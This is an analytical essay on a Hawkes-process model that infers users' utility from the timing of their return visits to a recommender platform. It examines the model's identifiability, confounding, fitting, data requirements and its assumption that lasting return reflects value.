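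Finding two components does not prove that there are two processes, because a single effect that fades quickly at first and slowly later can look like a sum of exponentials. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) reports a simulation in which events came from a smooth power-law kernel and the fitted model approximated this kernel with a sum of exponentials. The fit overestimated the infectivity by about 0.2 or more for most true values, and standard checks usually failed to reject the wrong model when the infectivity was well below 1.

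If there is only one effect, the fast and slow infectivities should rise and fall together from session to session. Evidence for two effects has to come from content that changes one infectivity relative to the other, as the clips and lessons do.

### Similar decay rates and narrow feeds

If both decay rates equal β, a session's kernel is (α₁ + α₂)βe^(−βx). The data then determine only the sum of the infectivities, and hence only u₁ + u₂. Session A, with infectivities of 0.4 and 0.1, is indistinguishable from session B, with 0.1 and 0.4, however long the record is.

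Nearly equal rates are almost as bad. With rates of 4 and 1, the number of visits A has directly triggered exceeds B's by 0.14 at the delay where the difference is largest. With rates of 1.2 and 1, the largest difference is 0.02, about a seventh as much. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, so detecting the smaller difference takes roughly fifty times as many sessions.

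When the gap is small, pooling users who seem to have the same decay rates can provide more data. If there is no gap, the platform needs information other than visit times, such as survey answers after some sessions. Until it has evidence of a gap, it should not rank by the slow vector, because the split between the two vectors may be arbitrary.

Too little variety in what users see is easier to fix, because the platform can randomise part of what it shows. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that recommenders narrow the range of content people see over time, and ranking by estimated utility could do the same.

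The model averages the items in each session, so the way exploratory items are grouped affects how informative they are. Suppose a platform is willing to show a user twenty exploratory items, and each session has twenty items. Placing one random item in each of twenty sessions moves each session vector only a twentieth as far as filling a session with items on one randomly chosen theme. Information about the user vectors grows with the square of this movement, so the twenty sessions together provide 20 × (1/20)², or a twentieth, of the information from one themed session. Putting twenty unrelated random items in one session does no better, because their differences average out. Themed sessions are therefore about twenty times as informative for the same number of exploratory items, if users are willing to sit through them.

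### Feeds that react to the user

Almost every large platform violates the assumption that content is independent of past visits, because its feed adapts to what users do. Agarwal and colleagues call the assumption crucial, because content that depends on earlier visits becomes a random variable that can influence later visits. But the platform has a record of what it showed, and using that record solves part of the problem.

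Bonnet and colleagues explain that the likelihood of a marked process has one part for the event times and one for the marks, which here are the content of each session. They assume independent marks, but the likelihood also splits this way when each session's content depends on earlier sessions. If the feed chooses content using only recorded history and independent randomness, the content part does not contain the user's unknown parameters, so leaving it out does not change which parameter values fit best. A fit that includes the times and content of all past sessions is therefore valid in principle, even if the feed reacts to visits.

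In practice, separating the two effects requires a record of everything that influenced the feed and also affects returns, such as notifications or activity on the company's other apps. The content must also keep varying, but it may stop doing so once the feed settles on a few topics. The consistency theorem assumes that the process has stable long-run behaviour, which may not be true if the feed keeps learning.

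The model of visits must be correct too, and a reactive feed makes errors in it more harmful. Suppose a user visits at a rate of 0.5 per hour in free periods and 0.1 in working periods, with equal time in each. Content does not affect either rate. The feed shows clips if the previous gap was under two hours and lessons otherwise. Short gaps are more common in free periods, so about 95% of clip sessions fall in free periods, compared with 69% of lesson sessions. The average return rate just after a session is therefore 0.48 per hour for clips and 0.38 for lessons. A model with a constant baseline would attribute at least some of this difference to the clips. If the platform had chosen between clips and lessons at random, the rate would have been 0.43 after both.

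Other hidden causes work the same way. During a football tournament, a fan watches more match clips and opens the app more often, but the clips may not be the reason they return. Randomising the content offered makes it independent of the tournament, even if the platform does not know about the tournament. However, the model defines a session by the items the user interacts with, and a fan offered random videos will still pick the football. The analysis should therefore compare sessions by what the platform randomly offered, since what the user chose to watch may reflect their mood.

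### When drift looks like a lasting effect

A changing baseline can produce a false slow effect even if the platform shows everyone the same content. When someone has a lot of free time for a few weeks, their visits cluster, and a model with a constant baseline can fit the cluster only through an effect of earlier visits on later ones.

Jung and Lee (2026), in *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, analyse this problem for events that respond to an unobserved signal. They construct Hawkes processes that have the same average rate and correlations over time as processes driven by such a signal, although the causes differ. Hawkes gave an example with one type of event in 1971.

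In the simplest case, past visits have no effect and the visit rate varies around a mean m with variance s². Suppose the correlation between the rates at two times x apart is e^(−κx). The best prediction that adds up contributions from past visits then has the form of a Hawkes process with

apparent infectivity = 1 − 1/√(1 + 2s²/(κm))

apparent decay rate = κ√(1 + 2s²/(κm))

A user might alternate between busy phases with 0.2 visits per day and free phases with 1 visit per day, each lasting 20 days on average. Then m = 0.6, s² = 0.16 and κ = 0.1. The apparent infectivity is 0.60, with an average delay of about four days. An analyst would conclude that earlier visits triggered 60% of all visits, although they triggered none. If the phases last 100 days on average, the apparent infectivity rises to 0.81 and the average delay to nine and a half days. Slow drift therefore looks like the kind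 of lasting effect that the model calls utility.

Maximum likelihood uses more than averages and correlations, so its estimates may differ from these figures. Jung and Lee show that the pattern of events in groups of three can help distinguish the two explanations, but in their simulations this is substantially limited when the signal is weak. They also find that observing a proxy for the signal reduces the distortion. A platform could use holidays, school terms and total site traffic as proxies.

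Several statistical results support the time-varying baseline that Agarwal and colleagues propose. *Likelihood inference of the non-stationary Hawkes process with non-exponential kernel* (2024) proves that maximum likelihood can be consistent for a process whose behaviour changes over time. *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) gives conditions for consistency when the baseline drifts randomly, and *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) provides guarantees for detecting which event streams excite one another when baselines vary.

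A flexible baseline can also absorb a real effect. In the simulations of temporary self-excitation in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026), methods that smoothed the background either absorbed real bursts or detected false ones, depending on how much they smoothed. Using the data to choose between a burst of self-excitation and a burst in the background kept false detections below 1% when only the background had changed, with a modest loss of power. But Sornette lists as a condition for success that the duration of the triggering effect be clearly different from the time scale of background changes. A daily cycle is easy to separate from an effect that lasts a week. If utility affects visits for two weeks and the user's free time also changes every two weeks, visit times alone may not be enough to separate the two.

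The user's tastes can also change, and a time-varying baseline does not correct for that. Agarwal and colleagues suggest collecting data and updating the ranking often enough that tastes stay roughly constant between updates, but this leaves fewer visits for each estimate.

Randomising content gives more protection against drift, because a free fortnight should raise returns equally after every kind of session. Drift may then distort the average infectivity, but differences between kinds of content should remain informative. The standard link function cannot represent a distorted average because it fixes the two infectivities of a neutral session, so the fit may change the decay rates or the user vectors instead. Estimating these two constants for each user would avoid this, but would add two parameters per user and require at least one more kind of session. The ranking does not use the constants,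 so an error in them would not change the order of the items.

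## Fitting the model and testing it

An analyst who fits the return-visit model to a platform's logs must first decide when one visit ends and the next begins. A simple rule is to merge visits less than 30 minutes apart, but some of the merged visits are impulsive returns. If the fast effect brings users back after six hours on average, 8% of the visits it triggers come within half an hour and are lost. If the average delay is one hour, 39% are lost. The likelihood must also leave out the half hour after each visit, because no new visit can begin then. Repeating the fit with cutoffs of ten minutes and one hour shows how much the estimates depend on the rule.

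The time unit doesn't affect the fit as long as it is consistent. A decay rate of 4 per day equals 1/6 per hour, and infectivities have no unit. The log must contain exact times. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, a review of the field, that records which only count events per period require other estimation methods.

The item embeddings stay fixed during the fit, and they should come from data older than the visits in the record. Otherwise, engagement from the same weeks could leak information about the returns into the embeddings.

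The log should record what the platform offered in each session, which part of the offer was random, and what the user chose. It should cover every user up to the same end date, including those who have stopped coming. Dropping them would remove the longest absences from the data and make the sessions before those absences look better than they were.

### Maximising the likelihood

The likelihood needs the intensity at every visit, which the fast and slow running totals supply. Let Δ be the gap between visit k − 1 and visit k, and let α₁ and α₂ be the infectivities of session k − 1. Just before visit k, the fast total F and the slow total S are

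F(k) = e^(−β₁Δ) × (F(k − 1) + α₁β₁)

S(k) = e^(−β₂Δ) × (S(k − 1) + α₂β₂)

Both totals are zero at the first visit, and the intensity at visit k is μ + F(k) + S(k). The log-likelihood of a record that ends at time T is then

log L = Σ log(μ + F(k) + S(k)) − μT − Σ [α₁(1 − e^(−β₁(T − t))) + α₂(1 − e^(−β₂(T − t)))]

where both sums run over all visits, and in the second one t, α₁ and α₂ are the time and infectivities of each session.

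In the earlier example, a user with μ = 0.3 and decay rates of 4 and 1 watches clips at time 0 and language lessons at time 0.5. Just before the second visit, F is 0.217 and S is 0.061, so the intensity is 0.577. If the record ends at time 1, the terms after the first sum come to 1.000, and the log-likelihood is log 0.3 + log 0.577 − 1.000 = −2.753. Swapping the user's moreishness and utility vectors changes the log-likelihood only to −2.756. A single return therefore gives almost no information about which vector is which, especially at this delay, which is close to where the two kernels cross.

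Laub and colleagues credit this method to *Maximum likelihood estimation of Hawkes' self-exciting point processes* (Ozaki, 1979). Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of sessions. Agarwal and colleagues instead use a computation whose time grows with the square of that number, and they limit the time by cutting the record into blocks of 1,000 sessions. For the 1,024,000 sessions in one of their simulations, evaluating the likelihood once would involve over 500 billion pairs of sessions without the blocks and about 511 million with them, compared with about a million steps using the running totals.

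No formula gives the best parameter values, so a computer has to search for them. Agarwal and colleagues adjust all the parameters together with Adam, a standard gradient method from machine learning. Laub and colleagues cite a warning that such searches can fail to converge, or can depend heavily on their starting values, when the likelihood is very flat near its maximum. In this model, the likelihood is that flat when the two decay rates are close.

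With the link function (x + 1)/4 and fixed decay rates, the intensity at each visit is a linear function of the baseline and the two user vectors. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, and the rest of the log-likelihood is linear, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. The analyst can therefore try a grid of decay rates, fit the baseline and user vectors for each pair, and keep the pair that fits best. If many different pairs fit almost equally well, the data do not determine the decay rates.

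### Checking the fit

Even the best-fitting parameters may fit the data badly. The usual check, time-rescaling, replaces each gap between visits with the integral of the fitted intensity over that gap. If the model is correct, the rescaled gaps are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. Bonnet and colleagues give a version of this theorem for marked Hawkes processes. In the example, the gap of 0.5 after the clips becomes 0.15 + 0.346 + 0.039 = 0.535, so the model implies that 41% of returns after such a session would come sooner.

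A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare the rescaled gaps with the exponential distribution, but Bonnet and colleagues show that both obvious ways of using it are unreliable. If the test uses the same data as the fit, it accepts the model too often, because the parameters were chosen to match those data. If the analyst fits the model to one record and tests it on another, the test rejects a correct model too often, because the estimates contain errors. The remedy they describe requires many independent records with the same parameters. The analyst fits the model to each record, averages the estimates and repeats the test on small random subsets. If the model is correct, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

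Users do not share parameters, so the records would have to be separate stretches of one user's history. The analyst should also check the rescaled gaps separately for each kind of preceding session. A model could get the overall distribution of gaps right while predicting returns too early after lessons and too late after clips, which would distort the ranking.

Bonnet and colleagues also describe a test of whether marks have any effect. Applied to a recommender, it would start from a model fitted with no content effect and measure how steeply the likelihood rises as that effect moves away from zero. The platform could then avoid fitting the full model to users whose returns show no sign of depending on what they watched.

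Testing whether the two decay rates differ is harder. Bonnet and colleagues give a test for the equality of two parameters, but it relies on estimates that are approximately normal around a well-defined true value. This condition fails when the rates are equal, because the data then determine only the sum of the two user vectors. The analyst can instead use a simulation, which involves fitting a model with one decay rate, generating many artificial records from it, and fitting both the one-rate and two-rate models to each record. The data support a second rate if it improves the fit to the real record clearly more than it improves the fit to most of the artificial ones.

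For the last check, the analyst fits the model to the earlier part of each record, carries the running totals forward and calculates the log-likelihood of the later visits. To support separating utility from moreishness, the full model has to beat a version with the same two decay rates in which content changes the number of returns but not their timing. Beating a model with a constant visit rate would show only that visits cluster.

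The expected improvement is small. Suppose half of a user's sessions are like the clips, half are like the lessons, and only the latest session affects the next visit. Knowing which kind of session came last then improves the log-likelihood of the next visit by about 0.008 nats (natural-log units). Even if all the parameters were known exactly, it would take about a thousand held-out visits to distinguish this improvement from zero at two standard errors.

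### Four simulations

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on artificial data generated by the model itself. They simulated one user and a catalogue of 1,000 items, with embeddings of ten numbers, a baseline of 0.3 and, in most runs, decay rates of 4 and 1. Sessions contained one to six items chosen at random, and about 80% contained only one. For most of the simulations, they built the catalogue by picking ten perpendicular directions at random, placing each item near one of them and adding a little noise.

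In the first simulation, one of the ten directions was the moreishness vector and another was the utility vector. The fit recovered both, and the error (the distance between the estimated and true vectors, divided by the true vector's length) fell as the number of sessions grew.

The second simulation kept the slow decay rate at 1 and varied the fast one from 1 to 5, using 1,024 blocks of 1,000 sessions each. As the identifiability argument predicts, the errors in both user vectors were very high when the two rates were equal and fell sharply as the gap widened, levelling off when the fast rate reached 4. Even with equal rates, the estimates of the baseline and the decay rates were reasonably accurate.

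The other two simulations compared ranking by the estimated utility vector with ranking by engagement. Agarwal and colleagues do not model engagement, so they assumed that it follows the sum of the two user vectors. Each method picked its ten highest-scoring items. They measured utility by the slow infectivity of a session with those items, which has a maximum of 0.5. Ranking by the estimated utility vector reached this maximum in both simulations.

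The third simulation tilted the moreishness vector away from the utility vector by an amount s. The vectors were perpendicular at s = 0 and partly opposed at positive values. The engagement ranker's utility dropped steeply as soon as s became positive, and Agarwal and colleagues report that even a small misalignment reduces utility by almost half.

The catalogue explains this sudden drop. One cluster of items lies along the utility vector and another lies almost along the moreishness vector, with hardly anything in between. An item at the centre of the utility cluster has an engagement score of 1 − s/√(1 + s²), and one at the centre of the moreish cluster scores 1/√(1 + s²). The noise spreads the scores within each cluster by about 0.1, which gives roughly these results:

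| s | Score, utility cluster | Score, moreish cluster | Utility items in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 10 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0 |

At s = 0 the clusters tie and share the list equally, so a tilt of 0.2 in either direction is enough for one cluster to fill the whole list. If the catalogue had items in every direction, the engagement ranker would choose items halfway between the two vectors, and its utility would fall gradually, from 0.43 at s = 0 to 0.41 at s = 0.2 and 0.35 at s = 1.

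The tie also depends on giving both vectors equal weight in engagement. If moreishness counted only 80% as much as utility, the utility cluster would still score higher at s = 0.1, by 0.92 to 0.80. The "half the utility" result partly reflects the link function, which gives an item with zero utility an infectivity of 0.25, half the maximum. The engagement ranker's list in this simulation has almost no utility for the user by the model's measure.

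The fourth simulation fixed s at 0.2 and varied the share of items near the utility vector, placing the rest near the moreishness vector. The engagement ranker did badly when useful items were scarce and improved as their share grew. The two clusters tie exactly because each vector has the same dot product with their sum, so noise determines which items reach the top ten. The list therefore contains useful items in about the same proportion as the catalogue. A real engagement ranker might do better or worse, depending on what drives its clicks and watch times.

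These simulations show that the estimation works when people behave as the model assumes and the platform shows random content, but they cannot show whether people do behave that way. The comparison with engagement is even weaker evidence, because the size of the difference depends on a catalogue and a competing method that were both invented.

### How many sessions the method needs

The simulation of decay rates used 1,024,000 sessions from a single user, which would take about 560 years to accumulate at five sessions a day.

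Even this comparison favors the method, because the simulated slow effect is hardly a lasting one. With the simulation's parameters, the user averages about 0.66 visits per unit of time. If that corresponds to five visits a day, one unit is about 3.2 hours, so the fast effect has an average delay of 48 minutes and the slow effect one of 3.2 hours. If the slow effect had an average delay of a week, the same user would make about 35 visits in that time, nearly all with other causes, and the effect of any one session would be harder to detect.

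Shorter records might still be useful, but the published results provide little evidence about them. Agarwal and colleagues plot the error for up to about 1,100 blocks, on a scale marked at 1% and 10%, and each block contains 1,000 sessions. Statistical theory can help estimate the error for shorter records. Bonnet and colleagues state that, for unmarked Hawkes processes, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the record's length. If the same holds here, the error for a user with 1,000 sessions is 32 times as large as for one with 1,024,000.

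The Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from the true parameters, gives an estimate of the size of the error. For the simulation's settings, a rough calculation gives a relative error in the utility vector of about 100/√n after n sessions, before imposing any limit on the vector's length. The table also shows how often the estimate would identify which of the ten clusters has the most utility, which is much easier than estimating the whole vector.

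| Sessions | Time at five visits a day | Error in utility vector | Best cluster identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 months | 316% | 34% |
| 12,000 | 6.6 years | 91% | about 95% |
| 100,000 | 55 years | 32% | almost always |
| 1,024,000 | 561 years | 10% | almost always |

A platform could therefore find a user's best cluster with about a hundredth of the data used in the simulation, but collecting that much would still take years for a heavy user and more than a century for someone who visits twice a week. Random guessing would pick the best cluster 10% of the time, so seven months of data from a heavy user gives some information, but not enough to use for ranking.

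For comparison, *Self-exciting point process modeling of conversation event sequences* (2012) fits Hawkes processes to records of individual people's conversations. The busiest people in its two datasets had 2,397 and 2,886 events. That many events can be enough to fit a basic Hawkes process, which has three parameters, but the recommender model has 23.

Smaller embeddings would require fewer sessions. If items are spread evenly over all dimensions, the number of sessions needed for a given error grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Compared with ten dimensions, three would need about a tenth as many sessions and a hundred would need a hundred times as many. But smaller embeddings also carry less detail, and a platform that describes items only by broad topic can't learn that a user values some cookery videos and merely gets stuck on others.

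The other remedy is to pool similar users and then refine the result for each user, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest. At two visits a week, about 115 users produce 12,000 sessions in a year, and about 10,000 users produce 1,024,000. The analyst should add up the users' separate log-likelihoods instead of merging their visits into one timeline, where one person's session would appear to trigger another person's visit. Each user should also keep their own baseline, because a model with a shared baseline could explain frequent users' clusters of visits only as an effect of past sessions.

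The difficult part is choosing which users to pool. Grouping people by what they click and how long they watch would put Ada and Ben together, because their sessions are identical. Their shared utility vector would then average what each of them values, and refining it for either one would again depend on that person's visits alone. Pooling works best if users who engage with content in the same way also value it in the same way, but then a platform has little need to separate value from engagement. Grouping users by survey answers, or by differences in how they return after the same randomised sessions, would avoid some of this problem.

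### Evidence from real return times

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested their model in a real-world setting, and nobody appears to have published a fit of it to a platform's data since. Three related papers don't test it either. *Individual-level Anxiety Detection and Prediction from Longitudinal YouTube and Google Search Engagement* (2020) uses similar data. It fits a separate Hawkes process to each participant's history of searches and videos, but with one kernel and the same infectivity for every event, and it uses the fitted parameters to help detect anxiety. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) models an "addictive stock" that builds up from past viewing, but it predicts watch time within sessions, not when people come back. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommender System as Slow and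 Fast Thinkers*, apply the two-system idea to the recommender instead of the user, giving difficult predictions more computation.

The most relevant evidence on real return times comes from commerce. In *Certifying What Helps Customer-Return Timing*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) asked whether extra information about customers improves predictions of when they return. They used data from Amazon reviews, the shopping sites Taobao and RetailRocket, and their employer Thumbtack, an American marketplace where customers send paid requests to professionals such as plumbers.

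When extra information doesn't improve a model, the information may be irrelevant or the method may be too weak to use it. To distinguish between these explanations, Lee and colleagues generated artificial data in which the season influenced the next gap with a known strength, then checked whether their model could find the influence. At strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, knowing the season improved the log-likelihood by 0.042, 0.143 and 0.337 nats per event, and at zero strength it made no difference. They then ran the same procedure on Thumbtack's real calendar and regional data and found no improvement. The method did detect a real signal in New York taxi pickups, where the hour of day improved the fit by 0.025 nats, about three times the variation between runs.

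Allowing the predicted rate to change with the time since the last event improved the fit much more, by 0.5 to 4.0 nats per event across the four datasets. The comparison model held the rate constant between events, which Lee and colleagues describe as a deliberate simplification that nobody would deploy. Such a large improvement also doesn't necessarily mean that the model can predict individual times between events. For example, if returns were completely random at a constant rate, correcting a fourfold overestimate of that rate would improve the fit by 1.6 nats per event.

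Once the model included this decay, the other information added almost nothing. Adding product or event category changed the fit by at most 0.06 nats on the three public datasets, which is within the variation between runs. On Thumbtack it worsened the fit by 0.47 nats, which Lee and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Without decay, category had improved the fit on all four datasets, by as much as 1.70 nats on RetailRocket. An analyst who adds content to a model that handles timing poorly could therefore mistake an improvement in modelling timing for an effect of content.

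Lee and colleagues also measured, without fitting a point process, how much of the variance in the logarithm of the gap any single piece of information could explain. They give the ceiling as about 5%, although their highest result is 6.3%, for the previous gap on RetailRocket. Category explained between 0.3% and 1.7%.

These results do not rule out a method that learns from the effect of content on return times, because the two-component model itself predicts that content explains only a tiny share of the variation in those times. In the example of clips and lessons, the kind of session explains only about 0.7% of the variance in the logarithm of the next gap, even though one kind has four times the slow infectivity of the other. The example's likelihood gain of 0.008 nats is about a fifth of the gain from the weakest planted season signal. The study could therefore have missed an effect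 large enough to matter for ranking. But the ceiling does confirm that a platform would need very many visits to find such an effect.

Thumbtack's data also differ from a feed's in ways that limit the comparison. Someone who has just hired a plumber usually has no reason to hire another, and Lee and colleagues find that the rate of return dips after an event before it recovers. A Hawkes process with positive kernels can't represent this dip, because each event can only raise the rate. Thumbtack's customers mostly return when something in their home needs work, whereas a person may reopen a video app because of what they watched an hour ago.

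The categories are also coarse. Amazon's data have essentially one type of event and Taobao's have 17, and a category such as "plumbing" or "purchase" does not record whether the experience was good. When a useful session and a disappointing one have the same label, their different effects on return average out. Item embeddings could distinguish them, but only if the embeddings contain features related to utility. Lee and colleagues also did not run the planted-signal test on category, so their negative result for it is less secure than the one for calendar and region.

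Their test would be easy to adapt to a feed. A platform could keep its users' real sessions and session counts, choose a pair of user vectors and decay rates, and generate artificial visit times from the model. It would then fit the model to the artificial visits with the same software it uses on real ones. Repeating this with progressively weaker effects would show the smallest difference between moreishness and utility that the platform could detect with its data. If the fit cannot recover the chosen vectors, the platform should not rank by vectors estimated from real visits.

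## Whether a lasting effect on return measures utility

Even if a platform knew exactly which content has the slow effect on a user's visits, it would know only what keeps bringing the user back. To conclude that the user values this content, the platform needs the model's bridging assumption that utility affects return for longer than impulse does. This requires that sessions users value make them more likely to come back days or weeks later, and that nothing else about a session has an equally lasting effect. Visit times cannot confirm either condition, because they don't include users' judgements.

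Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the assumption tends to hold. They accept that someone may keep returning to a platform that does not serve their long-term goals, but they expect return visits, in aggregate, to give better "directional" information about utility than engagement does.

### The case for the assumption

People often decide whether to return to an app when they are not looking at its feed. A viewer who could not stop watching at midnight can decide at breakfast that the app is not worth another evening. Agarwal and colleagues consider long-run return more likely to be a conscious System 2 decision, and they cite two studies as evidence that utility and long-term retention are associated.

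A Netflix subscription makes the decision to stay explicit. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) argue that because the company relies on monthly fees and members can easily cancel, raising revenue through product changes is roughly the same as raising the value members get from the product. Netflix therefore tests new algorithms for two to six months and compares cancellation rates and viewing time between groups.

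However, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report a correlation between viewing time and retention, with no separate measure of what members think of their viewing. It therefore supports using engagement as a stand-in for retention, but not retention as a stand-in for utility. Netflix relies on viewing time partly because retention is hard to measure precisely. If half of the members in a test stay, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 2 million members per group. When retention rises in a test but viewing does not, Netflix tends to attribute the result to chance and repeat the test, and the gain usually disappears. This is statistically sensible, but it also means Netflix would be more suspicious of a change that led people to watch less and value the service more.

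In the other study, *Clickbait Content May Not Be Click-worthy*, Muddiman and Scacco (2019) showed 1,535 American internet users political news from a fictional outlet, with or without a headline designed to provoke outrage. On five-point scales, the outrage headline lowered people's stated desire to engage from 2.75 to 2.59, their trust from 3.51 to 3.43 and the outlet's credibility from 3.49 to 3.42. These differences are small, and the study could not measure return visits because the outlet did not exist. Stated engagement also fell along with trust, so the study does not show a case in which return would have been a better guide than engagement.

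Search engines provide a stronger argument. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug made Bing show very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Bing measured its progress by its share of queries and its revenue, so by those measures the bug was an improvement.

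To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Total queries equal the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, the design fixes the number of users. Queries per session should fall if people find their answers faster, provided they are not giving up. Sessions per user should rise if satisfied users come back more often, and Bing made this number a key part of its criterion. Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each. A fault that raises queries per session to 2.2 looks like a 10% gain in total queries. If the user then starts to go elsewhere and has only 8 sessions a month, the total drops to 17.6 queries, 12% below where it started.

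Bing is a good precedent for the bridging assumption, because a large company found that an engagement count rose when service was bad and decided to measure return instead. But Kohavi and colleagues assume that satisfied users return more often and do not check this against users' own judgements. Search also suits the assumption unusually well, because people can quickly tell whether a result answered their question, can easily switch to another search engine, and have new questions every day. Even so, Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user if they could have identified them. Someone whose search fails may try again an hour later, and the failure then adds to the number of sessions.

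None of these three sources compares how long utility and impulse affect return, which is what the model needs to know.

### Habit and addiction

An unwanted habit can affect return for longer than a useful session does, and the habits that Allcott and colleagues measured lasted for weeks. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction, in which a user's presence on the platform may be unrelated to their experience there, out of their model.

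Addiction of that kind would do little harm to the ranking. If someone opens an app every morning regardless of what they saw the day before, the visits belong in the baseline rate, and the slow vector can still reflect the differences between sessions. Habits distort the ranking more when some content builds them faster than other content. Suppose a session of clips directly triggers 0.05 visits through its utility and 0.15 through the habit it builds, while a session of lessons triggers 0.15 through utility and none through habit. If utility and habit fade at about the same speed, the fit combines their effects. The clips get a slow infectivity of 0.20 and the lessons 0.15, so the clips rank higher despite having a third of the utility.

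Economists have a theory of such habits, and its mathematics closely resembles that of the slow effect. In the version that *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* applies to short videos, past consumption leaves behind an addictive stock S, which changes from one period to the next:

next S = (1 − δ) × current S + C

Here C is current consumption, and δ is the share of the stock that fades each period. A larger stock makes further consumption more attractive. The slow running total in the return-visit model follows the same kind of rule, shrinking by a fixed proportion per unit of time and growing with each session. A stock that loses 10% a day has a decay rate of about 0.105 per day, which corresponds to an average delay of nine and a half days. Agarwal and colleagues would attribute high utility to content that an economist of addiction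 would say adds to the user's addictive stock.

The short-video study fitted its theory to two sets of viewing records. One covers 10,000 volunteers and about a million interactions on a mobile platform. The other covers 1,411 users of Kuaishou, almost all of whom had been shown the same 3,327 videos. The model estimates how much a user likes a video as

aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the logarithm of the time spent on the video (plus one) and T is the stock from earlier videos in the session. The first term is the initial benefit of watching and the second is satiation. If w is positive, earlier viewing makes current viewing more rewarding, which the study interprets as addiction.

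The estimate of w was positive in both datasets. On average, watching became more rewarding for 6.7 minutes among the volunteers and 4.9 minutes on Kuaishou, then less rewarding as users tired. Records of advertisements on the shopping site Taobao showed almost no such pattern. Addiction in this sense was close to zero for people who had watched fewer than 100 videos and strongest for those who had watched 100 to 200. For those who had watched more than 300, it was moderate but lasted longer. The study then trained a language model to imitate the users and gave it more varied recommendations, which moved the peak in reward from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3.

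An appeal that rises and fades within minutes fits the idea that people get bored with content that is merely moreish, so these results partly support Agarwal and colleagues. But they do not show whether addiction brings people back the following week, because the study calculates the stock separately for each session and starts a new session after any gap of more than an hour. It also sets δ to 0.9 per video, so under the theory's rule each video counts only a tenth as much as the one after it. The study measures liking by engagement (the predicted probability of a click plus the share of the video watched) and did not ask users what they valued. A positive w could therefore mean that people who are enjoying a session watch more of each video.

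Livella, Bolis and colleagues simulated a longer period in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (2026). Each simulated user combined a habitual system, which repeats whatever was rewarding before, with a goal-directed system that plans ahead. When the recommender maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over their best long-term strategy, while those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. The simulated users who kept returning were therefore more likely to be addicted than well served. Adding a module that discouraged long sessions reduced addictive use, but with the first version of the module many users eventually stopped visiting.

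The simulated users got their well-being mainly from activities off the platform, so the healthy ones left, as expected. The simulation shows that the bridging assumption can fail badly, but not how often it does. It also shows that the term System 1 is ambiguous. A habit is automatic, as System 1 is supposed to be, but what the habitual system has learned lasts until new experience changes it, whereas the return-visit model assumes that anything automatic is short-lived.

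A defender of the assumption could answer that habits form through repetition, and so depend more on how regularly someone uses an app than on the content of any one session. Habit would then raise returns about equally after all sessions, and experiments that randomise content would still identify what users value. This is plausible for a mixed feed, but less so for a game that rewards players for every consecutive day they log in, because there the content creates the routine.

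### Services that end the need for them

Sometimes the best service gives people no reason to return. Suppose the users of two job sites visit every day until they find work. Each visit has a 10% chance of leading to a job on the better site and a 2% chance on the worse one. On average, users make 10 visits to the better site and 50 to the worse one.

Single items in a feed can differ in the same way. A video that explains how to repair a dripping tap ends the viewer's interest in taps, whereas one that stops before the last step brings the viewer back. On Netflix, a film of about two hours can occupy a member for one night, while a series with as many as 60 hour-long episodes can occupy them for several weeks. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt observe that counting hours gives far too much credit to long series. Counting return visits has the same bias, since someone halfway through a series comes back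 for the next episode even if they would have valued a good film more. A platform could reduce this bias by treating a whole series as one item, but there is no equally simple correction for the repair videos.

The usual reply is that people have more than one need. Someone who finds an answer on Bing today will have another question tomorrow, and a good answer makes them more likely to ask it there. This reply holds if new needs arise while the memory of the last session still influences the user. A person who has just found a job may not look for another for years, and by then the old visit data will be of little use for working out what they want.

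Satisfied users can also bring in others. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt compared countries where Netflix had made a long-term change with countries where it had not. They concluded that if a change keeps more existing members, word of mouth may attract a comparable number of new ones, though they call these estimates quite unreliable. A job site could gain users this way even if those who find jobs never return. The return-visit model cannot measure this benefit because it analyses each user's visits separately.

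### Notifications, obligations and lack of alternatives

People also come back because they get a notification, because a friend expects an answer, or because they have no alternative. Such visits are weak evidence of what earlier sessions were worth, but they do not necessarily distort the slow vector, because the model compares the effects of different content on the same user. A weekly reminder email or a family group chat adds visits after both lessons and clips, so it has little effect on the comparison.

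The distortion arises when a session's content determines what follows. Someone who comments in a heated argument may receive eight notifications over the next week. If each has a 5% chance of bringing them back, the argument leads to 0.4 visits on average, as many as the language lessons produced through their slow effect in the earlier example. The model would assign the argument as much utility as the lessons.

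A platform can correct for its own notifications, because it has a record of them and can randomly withhold some to measure their effect. Social obligation is harder to correct for. A user may return because a colleague asked at lunch whether they had seen a post, but the platform has no record of the question, so posts that people talk about in person will appear to have lasting utility.

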